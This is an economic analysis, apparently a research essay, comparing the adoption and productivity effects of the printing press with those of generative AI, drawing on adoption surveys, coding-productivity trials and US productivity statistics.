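Martin Luther published his criticisms of the Church in October 1517, and by the end of that year printers in five cities had issued his writings. Between 1517 and 1520 his publications sold more than 300,000 copies. Zhao found that when a Luther pamphlet was printed both within 400 km of Wittenberg and farther away, the more distant editions came out only about a month later on average. The presses were already in place, so his writings could cross Germany in weeks. The 67 years between the first press and the Reformation are therefore a poor measure of how fast printing could spread an idea.

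Rubin estimated how much more likely cities with a press by 1500 were to become Protestant. The table gives the difference in percentage points, first with distance from Mainz as an instrument and then with only controls for recorded differences between cities.

| By | Using distance from Mainz | Controls only |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | 52 | not significant |
| 1560 | 44 | 9 |
| 1600 | 29 | 11 |

Rubin thinks the estimates with controls alone are too low. Places with many literate churchmen attracted printers but were less likely to abandon the Catholic Church, which would hide some of the effect of the press. The instrument is meant to avoid this problem, but Zhao's objections to it apply here as much as they do to the estimates for city growth. The abstract of the 2014 published version gives 29 percentage points as the minimum effect by 1600, but Rubin reaches that figure only with the instrument.

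The effect of early presses weakened over the century, probably because printing reached more cities and because rulers increasingly decided their subjects' religion. Data on pamphlets show a similar but less certain pattern. Of the German-speaking cities that printed a religious pamphlet before 1530, 43% had become Protestant by that year, compared with 30% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and it had almost disappeared by 1600.

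Dittmar and Seabold find that Protestant ideas also spread more in cities where several printers were competing just before 1517. The result holds when they use chance events that changed local competition, which makes it less likely that printers had gathered in cities already open to reform. The same cities were more likely to pass laws establishing public schools and welfare services. According to CORDIS, the Reformation also shifted construction and university study away from religious purposes, and the new public services eventually promoted city growth. But Cantoni compares German-speaking cities and finds that Protestant ones grew no faster than Catholic ones.

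The religious wars may also have destroyed some of printing's economic benefits. Dittmar argues that the Thirty Years War offset the gains of Germany's Protestant print cities. The population of German print cities grew 0.04 log points more than that of other cities between 1500 and 1600, but 0.18 less between 1500 and 1800. The two comparisons cover slightly different groups of cities, but together they suggest that print cities fell behind by about 0.22 log points after 1600, as if they had lost an extra fifth of their inhabitants and never made up the loss. The war was destructive enough to cause a loss of this size, since parts of north-eastern Germany lost up to 30% of their population.

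But these figures don't adjust for city size. In 1500, the German print cities in the longer comparison averaged about 12,500 inhabitants and the others 4,900. By Dittmar's European regression, that difference in size would slow the print cities' growth relative to the others by about 0.60 log points over three centuries. Adding this back turns their shortfall of 0.18 into an advantage of about 0.42. Adjusting the 1500–1600 figures the same way raises the print cities' advantage from 0.04 to about 0.28.

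The correction is crude, because it applies a European average to Germany and uses the average size of each group. Even so, it removes the apparent reversal after 1600. The war may have harmed print cities greatly, but the raw figures are not good evidence that it eliminated their gains.

### How long each effect took

The link between printing and lasting growth in income per head is the hardest to establish. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity began to grow around 1600 and sped up after about 1810. According to Queiró, most historians think that scientific knowledge did not drive growth until the second half of the nineteenth century. Mokyr and others argue that a scientific outlook spread among eighteenth-century elites and led them to collect useful facts, which helped industry long before anyone could explain them. Queiró's results for technology, chemistry and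 geology support Mokyr's view, but they concern city growth rather than income growth.

Each lag in the table starts from 1450. The lags would be 26 years shorter if they started from 1476, the average year in which early print cities got their first press. The dates for business practice and technical literature show when books became available, and any effect on output would have come later. The population data are too widely spaced to show when in the sixteenth century the faster city growth began.

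| Effect | Dates | Years since 1450 | Strength of the link to printing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | Mainz, about 1450; Gutenberg's Bible on sale by 1455 | 0–5 | Certain |
| Cheaper books | 1470–1500 | 20–50 | Strong: prices fell further where more printers competed |
| Higher pay for professors | Italy, 1470s to 1490s | 20–40 | Moderate: the timing fits, but there is no comparison group without printing |
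| Business practice | First arithmetic 1478, bookkeeping 1494, hundreds of manuals by 1550 | 28–100 | Strong for the supply of books, weak for changes in what merchants did |
| Reformation | 1517–1530 | 67–80 | Moderate: printing probably helped, but estimates of how much vary widely |
| Faster city growth | 1500–1600 | 50–150 | Moderate: the best estimate is 0.19 log points, if the controls are sufficient |
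| Technical literature | 1750–1800 | 300–350 | Strong for the supply of books, weak for their effect on growth |
| Sustained growth in income per head | England, starting between about 1600 and 1810 | 150–360 | Very weak: printing is one of many possible causes |

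## How fast is AI being adopted by comparison?

By spring 2026, three and a half years after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, 62% of American adults under 65 used generative AI. Gutenberg's Bible was not yet on sale at the same point after his invention. But most of these Americans use AI for only a small part of their work, and estimates of the share of firms using it range from about a tenth to more than two thirds.

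| What is counted | Among | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of generative AI | US adults aged 18–64 | Spring 2026 | 61.8% |
| Use for one's job | US workers | Spring 2026 | 45.2% |
| Use for work in the past week | US workers | Spring 2026 | 39.2% |
| Use of selected AI sites and apps | People aged 15–64 worldwide | Spring 2026 | 18.8% |
| Use in any business function | US firms | Autumn 2026 | 24.6% |
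| Use in producing goods or services | US firms | Late 2025 | about 10% |
| Work done with AI's help | US work hours | Spring 2026 | 6.3% |

### Counting people

The longest series on individual Americans comes from a quarterly online survey of 5,000 to 6,000 people. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, report that the share using generative AI for any purpose rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. They ask workers "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and whether they use it elsewhere, and count a yes to either, so the share can include people who use a chatbot only twice a year.

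Their companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, rose from 33.3% to 45.2% over the same period. It dipped to 31.0% in late 2024, so a single quarter's change is weak evidence of a trend.

Estimates from other surveys differ. In February 2026, the polling company Gallup found that half of US employees had used AI at work in the past year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*, but only 28% used it daily or weekly. A Federal Reserve survey of October 2025, covered by The Washington Times (2026), found that one in four workers used generative AI on the job. Bick and his colleagues got 41% within weeks of that survey, so growth can't explain the gap. It is probably due to differences in wording and in how the surveys recruit people.

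Microsoft estimates AI use from data its products send back rather than surveys, and adjusts the data for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines a user as someone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the latest update, puts adoption among working-age people in the second quarter of 2026 at 18.8% worldwide and 33.0% in the United States.

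The American figure is little more than half of the 61.8% in the household survey. One reason, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) points out, is that Microsoft counts only selected websites and apps, so it misses AI built into other software. Microsoft also counts only people who used the tools within the period, whereas the household survey sets no time limit.

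Cumulative counts are higher still. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* said more than 1.2 billion people had used AI tools at least once in under three years. By the company's other measure, 16.3% of working-age people used AI in the second half of 2025, or about 860 million out of some 5.3 billion. Part of the difference must be people who tried AI and stopped.

### Counting firms

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau meant this wording to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, Census Bureau, 2026). When it switched to asking about use "in any business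 function", the measured share jumped to about 18%.

The new series rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Bureau's data by the consultant Kent Applied. If use in production grew at the same rate as general use, about 14% of firms now use AI to produce goods or services (10% × 24.6 ÷ 17.3). This estimate is rough because the new wording raised measured use by different amounts across industries, including 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*).

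Allen also discusses a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives, which found in November 2025 that firms using AI employed 78% of the workforce. That figure is 60 percentage points higher than the share of firms using AI in Census Bureau data. Allen attributes much of this gap to firm size. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but provide 56% of the jobs, and they use AI the most. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that their rate in the Census data had reached 40.7% by October 2026. Printing also looked faster when measured by inhabitants instead of cities, because presses were concentrated in the largest places.

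But firm size explains less of the gap than Allen suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's survey responses by employment, which raises the adoption rate from 18% to 32% and closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in the surveys' questions and in who answers them. The Atlanta survey lists seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles, and counting only text generation by language models lowers its figure from 78% to 54%. Allen adds that executives may feel pressure to report using AI, while people answering the Census Bureau may still think only of substantial uses.

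### Counting hours and tasks

The share of American work hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Over roughly the same period, the share of workers who had used it for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. Dividing the first measure by the second gives the average intensity of use among weekly users:

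- 2024: 4.1 ÷ 28.2 = 14.5% of their hours, or 5.8 hours in a 40-hour week
- 2026: 6.3 ÷ 39.2 = 16.1% of their hours, or 6.4 hours

If users and non-users work equally long hours, new users account for about three quarters of the growth in AI-assisted hours (0.33 of 0.43 log points), and heavier use by each user accounts for the rest (0.10 log points).

Executives use AI less than this. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

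AI is thinly spread across the tasks people do at work. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 workers, showing them the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asking which they performed and which AI regularly helped them complete. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by most of the people who performed them. The share of people using AI for a task they performed ranged from zero for driving a truck to 61.3% for reading documents to gather technical information.

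Researchers can also study tasks through records of chatbot conversations, as Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, does in its Economic Index. However, the share of conversations about a task can differ from the share of workers who use AI for it, since one heavy user can produce thousands of chats. In the working paper behind the task survey, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) also find that such methods tend to assign too many chats to generic activities common to many occupations.

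### The spread across countries

The United Arab Emirates led Microsoft's ranking in the second quarter of 2026 with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). The United States came 21st, although many of the leading AI companies are American. Similarly, printing began in Germany, but in 1500 a smaller share of cities had presses there than in Switzerland, Denmark or the Netherlands.

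Microsoft estimates that AI use in the richer Global North rose from 22.9% in the first half of 2025 to 28.8% a year later, while use in the poorer Global South rose from 13.1% to 16.2%. Microsoft warns that the gap is widening. It grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, but the ratio of use in the North to use in the South barely changed, from 1.75 to 1.78. The estimates are weakest where data are scarce. Our World in Data notes that Microsoft assigns some countries a regional average and has limited coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China.

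### How fast has AI become cheaper?

Books became about 2% cheaper each year after Gutenberg. The fairest comparison for AI is the price of a fixed level of performance. Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index* tracked this price for models that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a broad knowledge test. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word, and the price of a million tokens fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. That is a 286-fold fall, or about 95% a year. At 2% a year, books would have taken about 280 years to become that much cheaper.

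The research institute Epoch AI found in March 2025 that AI prices had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score required, with a median of 50. It cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

The price of tokens is more like a printer's charge for copying than the price of a finished book, which also had to cover paper. With AI, the other main cost is often human time. Suppose an employee spends $40 worth of time briefing the AI and checking its report, and the AI itself costs $2. If the AI becomes 19 times cheaper, as it would in a year at the rate in Stanford's data, the total falls from $42 to about $40.11, or by 4.5%. Users also lose part of the saving if they switch to stronger models or to agents that generate many more tokens per task.

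### Matching the measures

A press in a city gave its residents a local supplier of printed material. The closest counterpart for AI is access through an internet connection or an employer. Allen treats the Atlanta survey's 78% as an upper bound on American workers' access to AI tools at work.

Owning a printed book is more like using AI regularly. Nobody counted book owners in 1500, but the number of books printed limits how many there could have been. Printers had produced about 12.6 million books by then, and Western Europe had about 70 million people. If no book had been lost and nobody had owned more than one, at most 18% of people could have owned a book, or 29% using the higher estimate of 20 million books. Many owners had several, so the true share must have been far lower.

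The printing-era equivalent of firms reorganising work around AI is merchants changing their business practices, but nobody counted how many early merchants did so. The Census Bureau has begun asking firms about staff training and workflow changes related to AI, but a yes could mean anything from a new template to a redesigned department.

The table counts years from each technology's first widely sold product, which was Gutenberg's Bible in 1455 for printing and ChatGPT in November 2022 for AI. A dash means there is no usable figure.

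| Stage | Printing | Years | AI | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a supplier | Cities with 58% of the urban population studied, 1500 | 45 | Employers of up to 78% of US workers, November 2025 | 3 |
| Any use | – | – | 62% of US adults under 65, spring 2026 | 3.5 |
| Regular use | Under 18–29% of people owned a printed book, 1500 | 45 | 39% of US workers used it weekly, spring 2026 | 3.5 |
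| Use in business | First printed arithmetic, 1478; share of firms unknown | 23 | 25% of US firms, autumn 2026 | 4 |
| Share of work hours | – | – | 6.3% in the US, spring 2026 | 3.5 |
| Reorganised work | – | – | – | – |

The AI figures come mostly from one rich country, while those for printing cover much of Europe. A worldwide comparison would make AI look slower, though still much faster than printing.

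### When did AI begin?

AI's adoption can also be measured from several dates before ChatGPT's release. AI became a research field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In 2012 a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and started the current wave of investment. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, the design that Baily and colleagues credit with the breakthrough in generative AI.

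Printing took 50 years, from 1450 to 1500, to reach cities with 58% of the urban population studied. The table compares this with the time AI took to reach 62% of American adults under 65.

| AI's start date | Years to spring 2026 | Printing at the same age | AI's speed relative to printing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, research field | 70 | 1520, Reformation under way | 0.7 times |
| 2012, image recognition | 14 | 1464, craft just leaving Mainz | 3.6 times |
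| 2017, transformer | 9 | 1459, a few men in Mainz | 5.6 times |
| November 2022, ChatGPT | 3.5 | 1453, Bible not yet on sale | 14 times |

These ratios understate AI's speed, because they compare actual use of AI with mere access to a press.

AI looks slower than printing only if one counts AI from its earliest beginnings and printing from a working machine. If both are counted from their earliest beginnings, printing's span is 455 years, from Chinese clay type in 1045 to 1500, which is 6.5 times as long as the 70 years since AI research began in 1956. Printing's span is 5.6 times as long as AI's if both are counted from a working invention (1450 and 2017), and about 13 times as long if both are counted from a product on sale (1455 and 2022). The comparison using 1045 and 1956 is the weakest, because today's models descend from the research that began in 1956, whereas nobody has shown that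 Gutenberg knew of Chinese type.

The start date should also match the technology a survey counts. ChatGPT's release is a sensible start date for generative AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming likewise count each technology from its first mass-market product, and they find that generative AI's overall use spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. ChatGPT's release makes less sense as a start date for the Census Bureau's series, because the Bureau's examples of AI included machine learning and voice recognition, which firms were using years before 2022.

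### Why AI reached users sooner

Printing could spread only as fast as printers travelled and found backers, and its growth also depended on more people learning to read. An AI company can serve a new city without sending anyone there, because it runs its models in data centres and sells access over the internet. Its customers can already read and write, and they already have the devices and internet connections they need.

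Differences between countries indicate how much this infrastructure matters. Microsoft reports that 90.1% of people in the Global North use the internet, compared with 65.7% in the South. In early 2026, AI use was 27.5% in the North and 15.4% in the South, or 30.5% and 23.4% of internet users. If internet access in the South rose to the North's level and the rate of AI use among those online stayed the same, the South's AI use would rise to about 21%, closing nearly half the gap. That is probably optimistic, since people who are still offline tend to be poorer and less educated than those online.

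Adoption also depends on how well models work in the local language. Microsoft links rapid growth in AI use in South Korea and Japan to models that had become much better in Korean and Japanese. In Japan, new government policies took effect at the same time, so better models may not explain all of the growth there.

### Does the speed carry over to intensity of use?

Existing networks made AI easy to try, but people still have to learn how to use it in their work. The St. Louis Fed article finds that workers with at least six months' experience with AI use it for more of their tasks, and that age, education and sex explain little of the difference between workers. If experience is the cause, today's new users should use AI for more tasks as they learn. However, people who find AI useful are also more likely to keep using it, which would produce the same pattern.

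Some obstacles to adoption have little to do with experience. Common predictions based on how well AI could do the tasks in each job imply that 61% of medical secretaries should be using it, but only 16.8% do. The researchers point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors in work with sensitive records.

Firms also differ in how heavily they use AI. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top tenth of its business customers by usage generate 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms. Tokens are a crude measure, since a long answer may be worth no more than a short one. Printing was similarly uneven, with a few cities producing most of the editions.

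AI use can intensify quickly where conditions suit it, as it has in software development. According to Microsoft, AI coding agents were involved in 83,000 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) on GitHub in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold rise in ten months. Code is already digital, and programmers can test much of it automatically, so they need less time to check an agent's work than a lawyer or nurse would.

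Across the whole economy, AI-assisted hours grew by about 28% a year between 2024 and 2026. By Van Zanden's figures, the number of editions printed each year grew by about 20% a year between 1455 and 1497. AI's lead on this measure is much smaller than its lead in reaching users, although starting from almost nothing raised printing's growth rate. Assisted hours also miss much of what agents do. If an employee spends ten minutes giving instructions to an agent that then works all night, the survey can record only the ten minutes.

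## What has AI done to productivity so far?

Workers usually finish individual tasks faster with AI, executives credit it with gains of about 2% at their firms, and US productivity is growing faster than it did before the pandemic. Most of that faster growth seems to have other causes. Printing also made one task much cheaper without a detectable effect on national productivity, but economists have no statistics from 1500 to show where the gain went. With AI, they can measure the gain in individual tasks, in firms and in the whole economy.

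### Trials of individual tasks

The first field studies of generative AI mostly found large gains. Baily and colleagues list five, all with positive results, covering programming, writing, customer service and other office work. Programmers using GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, completed a task almost 56% faster. Call-centre operators became 14% more productive with a conversational assistant. Writers using ChatGPT worked faster, wrote better, and shifted some of their effort from drafting to ideas and editing.

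The 56% comes from one set exercise. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that the programmers had to build an HTTP server, a program that delivers web pages. Everyday programming is rarely so self-contained. A larger set of randomised trials, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another big company, found that AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. But *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that most of the gain went to junior developers, and that senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

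The best-known negative result comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each of their 246 tasks was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. This is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

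In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents that carry out several steps on their own. The table covers both trials, with figures from METR (2026). The last column converts time per task into tasks per hour. If tasks take 19% longer, a programmer completes 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84, times as many per hour.

| Programmers | Trial | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Tasks per hour |
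|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | −16% |
| 10 of the same people | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | +22% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | +4% |

Both of the later results are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger than measured. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, and one participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. This selection bias will grow as AI improves, because the people and tasks that benefit most will be the hardest to get into a trial.

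*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) used Microsoft's own records to follow tens of thousands of its engineers from January to April 2026, when many of them began using the agents Claude Code and Copilot CLI. Engineers who adopted an agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, and the increase lasted through all four months. They already had older AI tools, so the 24% measures only what the agents added. However, engineers chose whether to adopt an agent, and some merged pull requests are worth much more than others.

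Other workplace studies have produced conflicting results. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite randomised trials that found no significant change in merged pull requests, and studies of usage records that found increases ranging from a few percent to over 60%. Studies also define productivity differently. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 different measures in research on coding assistants, with a single study typically using five. It concludes that the assistants can help, but that no simple result holds in every setting.

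The largest gains may come from people who have rebuilt their work around agents. Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced changes that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. However, AI models estimated the human time, and people who build a coding agent are not typical users.

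### What firms report

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 American financial executives, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, the executives said that AI had raised labour productivity at their firms by 1.8% in 2025. Their answers about how AI had changed revenue and staffing implied smaller gains, of about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

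Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects sales that haven't come yet and quality improvements that revenue doesn't capture. The executives may also have overestimated the gains, as METR's programmers did.

Even the smaller figures may overstate the benefit to the economy. Firms' gains were more closely tied to new products and better service than to lower costs. If one firm uses AI to win customers from another, its revenue per worker rises while its competitor's falls, and the country may produce no more overall.

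Most firms had also spent little. The median firm in the survey had 118 employees and planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, about $300 per employee. The executives expected productivity gains to grow to 3.0% that year. Evidence from outside the United States is similar so far, with the international survey by Yotzov and colleagues finding only small past changes in productivity and employment.

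AI had barely affected profits by 2025. Baily and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. Yet the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that companies increasingly mention AI when they explain productivity improvements on earnings calls. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, puts the sample at nearly 490,000 calls. Even a sample that large shows only what executives say, and those who have spent heavily on AI have good reason to call it a success.

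*Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs found a similar contrast in March 2026, with productivity gains of about 30% in two specific uses but no meaningful relationship across the economy.

Official industry data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, offer some support for a wider effect. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, Bureau staff Highfill and Samuels (2026) link AI to higher productivity and lower use of inputs in their main model, but the results are less robust when they change their assumption about when AI became widespread.

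### Where the gains go

AI still assists with only a small share of work. Americans used generative AI in 6.3% of their work hours in spring 2026. Suppose it raised output in those hours by 14%, as in the call centre, or by 26%, as in the trials with 4,867 developers. The gain in output per hour across the economy would be:

- 0.063 × 14% = 0.9%
- 0.063 × 26% = 1.6%

Over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, that is about 0.25 to 0.45 percentage points a year. The estimate could be too low, because counting assisted hours leaves out much of what agents do. But even this much might not show up in the national figures, for several reasons.

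Speeding up one task speeds up the whole job by less, because the task is only part of it. Suppose a software team spends ten hours on a new feature, three of them writing code and seven deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. AI halves the writing time to an hour and a half but adds half an hour of checking. The feature now takes nine hours, a saving of only 10%. If the person who approves new features was already too busy, the team won't release any more of them than before. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), gives such bottlenecks and the cost of reorganising work as possible reasons why gains on tasks have not led to matching gains in overall productivity.

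In written testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) warned that the quality of work can stagnate or fall when people use AI for tasks it does poorly, or rely on it too much. Someone else may then have to spend time fixing the result.

Workers may also keep some of the time they save for themselves. An employee who finishes a report an hour early and takes a longer lunch is better off, but paid hours and output stay the same. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some estimates of AI's effect assume that workers use all the time they save productively.

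Others may use the time to do better work. Some of METR's programmers said the quality of their work, including how much documentation or how many tests they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI. Better work wouldn't show up in productivity statistics unless customers paid more for it. The problem is worst in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue. If AI makes legal advice cheaper and statisticians don't fully adjust for the lower price, they will underestimate how much law firms produce.

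### US productivity since 2022

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so output per hour rose about 1.2% within the quarter.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
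|---|---|
| 1947–2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, annual rate | 4.9% |

Growth has therefore returned to its long-run average after an unusually weak decade. The quarterly figures are also subject to revision. *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported a first estimate of 3.6% for the third quarter, and the revision raised growth over the whole year from 2.1% to 2.4%. That 0.3-point revision is about as large as the yearly contribution from AI estimated above.

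The acceleration also began too early for AI to explain most of it. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. They still expect AI's future effects to be large and lasting.

The think tank CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* suggests labour hoarding as one such cause. Many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. When sales picked up, these firms could produce more without hiring, so output per hour rose without any new technology. Labour hoarding can explain only a temporary rise, so it will become a less plausible explanation if productivity keeps growing at 2.4%.

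If AI were responsible for the speedup in national productivity growth, the industries that use it most should have sped up most. The Kansas City Fed finds that industries with more AI use did have faster productivity growth, but that AI use explains little of the national speedup, most of which came from a few industries. Soto and colleagues compare sectors highly exposed to AI, such as finance and professional services, with sectors such as construction and hospitality. Productivity grew faster in the exposed sectors, but the trend in each group has been fairly steady.

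The information sector, which includes software, is the most promising exception. Since generative AI arrived, its productivity has grown much faster than usual and much faster than the economy's, according to the FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Programmers were early and heavy users of AI, so one would expect gains to appear there first. But Carollo and colleagues note that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Some of the sector's growth may therefore come from selling AI rather than using it.

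### Why data centres raise GDP but not productivity

Building AI infrastructure has a clearer effect on the economy than using AI. The Apollo economist Torsten Slok could not find AI in the macroeconomic data, but he estimates that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent US growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). Both can be true because GDP counts a data centre when a company builds it, whether or not anyone later uses it to work more efficiently.

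Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres, $60 billion of it on imported servers and $40 billion on American construction and installation. Investment rises by $100 billion, but GDP counts only domestic production, so statisticians subtract the imports and GDP rises by $40 billion. If the builders and electricians work 400 million extra hours, they produce $100 of output an hour. If that equals the national average, output and hours grow in the same proportion, and productivity stays the same.

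The finished data centre may raise labour productivity later by giving workers more equipment, but extra equipment alone doesn't raise TFP.

Imports make the net effect on GDP hard to estimate. Soto and colleagues find that software and computer equipment contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but that imports offset much of the investment in some quarters. Data centres may also displace other projects. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), weaker housing investment has so far offset the surge in data centres.

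### Are firms producing the same output with fewer people?

Productivity would also rise if firms used AI to maintain their output with fewer workers. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two research groups, reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005–19 trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

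The researchers caution that AI may not fully explain the gap, because interest rates rose and firms had hired unusually heavily during the pandemic. Even if AI did all the work of the missing 1.5 million workers, the country would be producing the same output with about 1% fewer workers, out of roughly 160 million. That is a productivity gain of only about 0.3% a year since ChatGPT's release.

Employment has declined most clearly among young workers. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, divides the economy into combinations of industry and state. In the 20% of combinations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Hiring dropped immediately, yet as late as September 2023 only 3.7% of US firms used AI to produce goods or services. Some firms may have cut hiring in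 anticipation of AI, but such an early drop suggests that it also had other causes.

Slower hiring can also reduce output elsewhere. Another Census Bureau paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), finds that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI were initially five percentage points less likely to have a job and earned 13% less, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. If they also produce less in those sectors, the lost output offsets some of the gains at the firms that would have hired them.

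The effects across all age groups remain small. The executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, with cuts at large companies and modest growth at small ones. Highfill and Samuels associate AI with a shift towards younger and less educated workers, the opposite of what the two Census Bureau papers suggest.

### What would count as AI showing up in the statistics?

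The bank RBC looks for productivity growth above 3% a year, the pace it associates with the spread of computers and the internet. It was writing after a quarter in which productivity grew at an annual rate of just 0.8%. Growth easily exceeded 3% in the third quarter of 2026, but it did not exceed 3% over the full year, and one quarter is a poor test.

Fast growth alone would not show what caused it either. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening productivity gap between sectors that are more and less exposed to AI, a lasting change in employment among exposed workers, and a link between firms' investment and their productivity. A rise in TFP would also be stronger evidence than a rise in labour productivity.

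AI has not yet met these tests for the US economy as a whole. Its effects are clear in investment, and may also be showing in the information sector's productivity and the hiring of young workers.

To lift productivity growth from the 1.5% of 2007–19 to RBC's 3%, AI would have to add 1.5 percentage points every year. If AI raises output in assisted hours by 26%, the share of work hours in which people use it would need to rise by almost six percentage points a year (1.5 ÷ 0.26). Between 2024 and 2026 it rose by about 1.3 points a year. Agents could make up some of the difference by getting far more done in each assisted hour, as they already seem to do for some programmers.

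## Which other cases belong in the reference class?

European printing is a biased sample because its appeal as a precedent for AI comes from knowing that Europe later grew rich. Kahneman's curriculum expert counted the 40% of teams that never finished, but a list of famous inventions leaves out technologies that never had a large effect. The European record can help a forecaster estimate how long a large effect took to arrive, but not how often technologies like printing have one.

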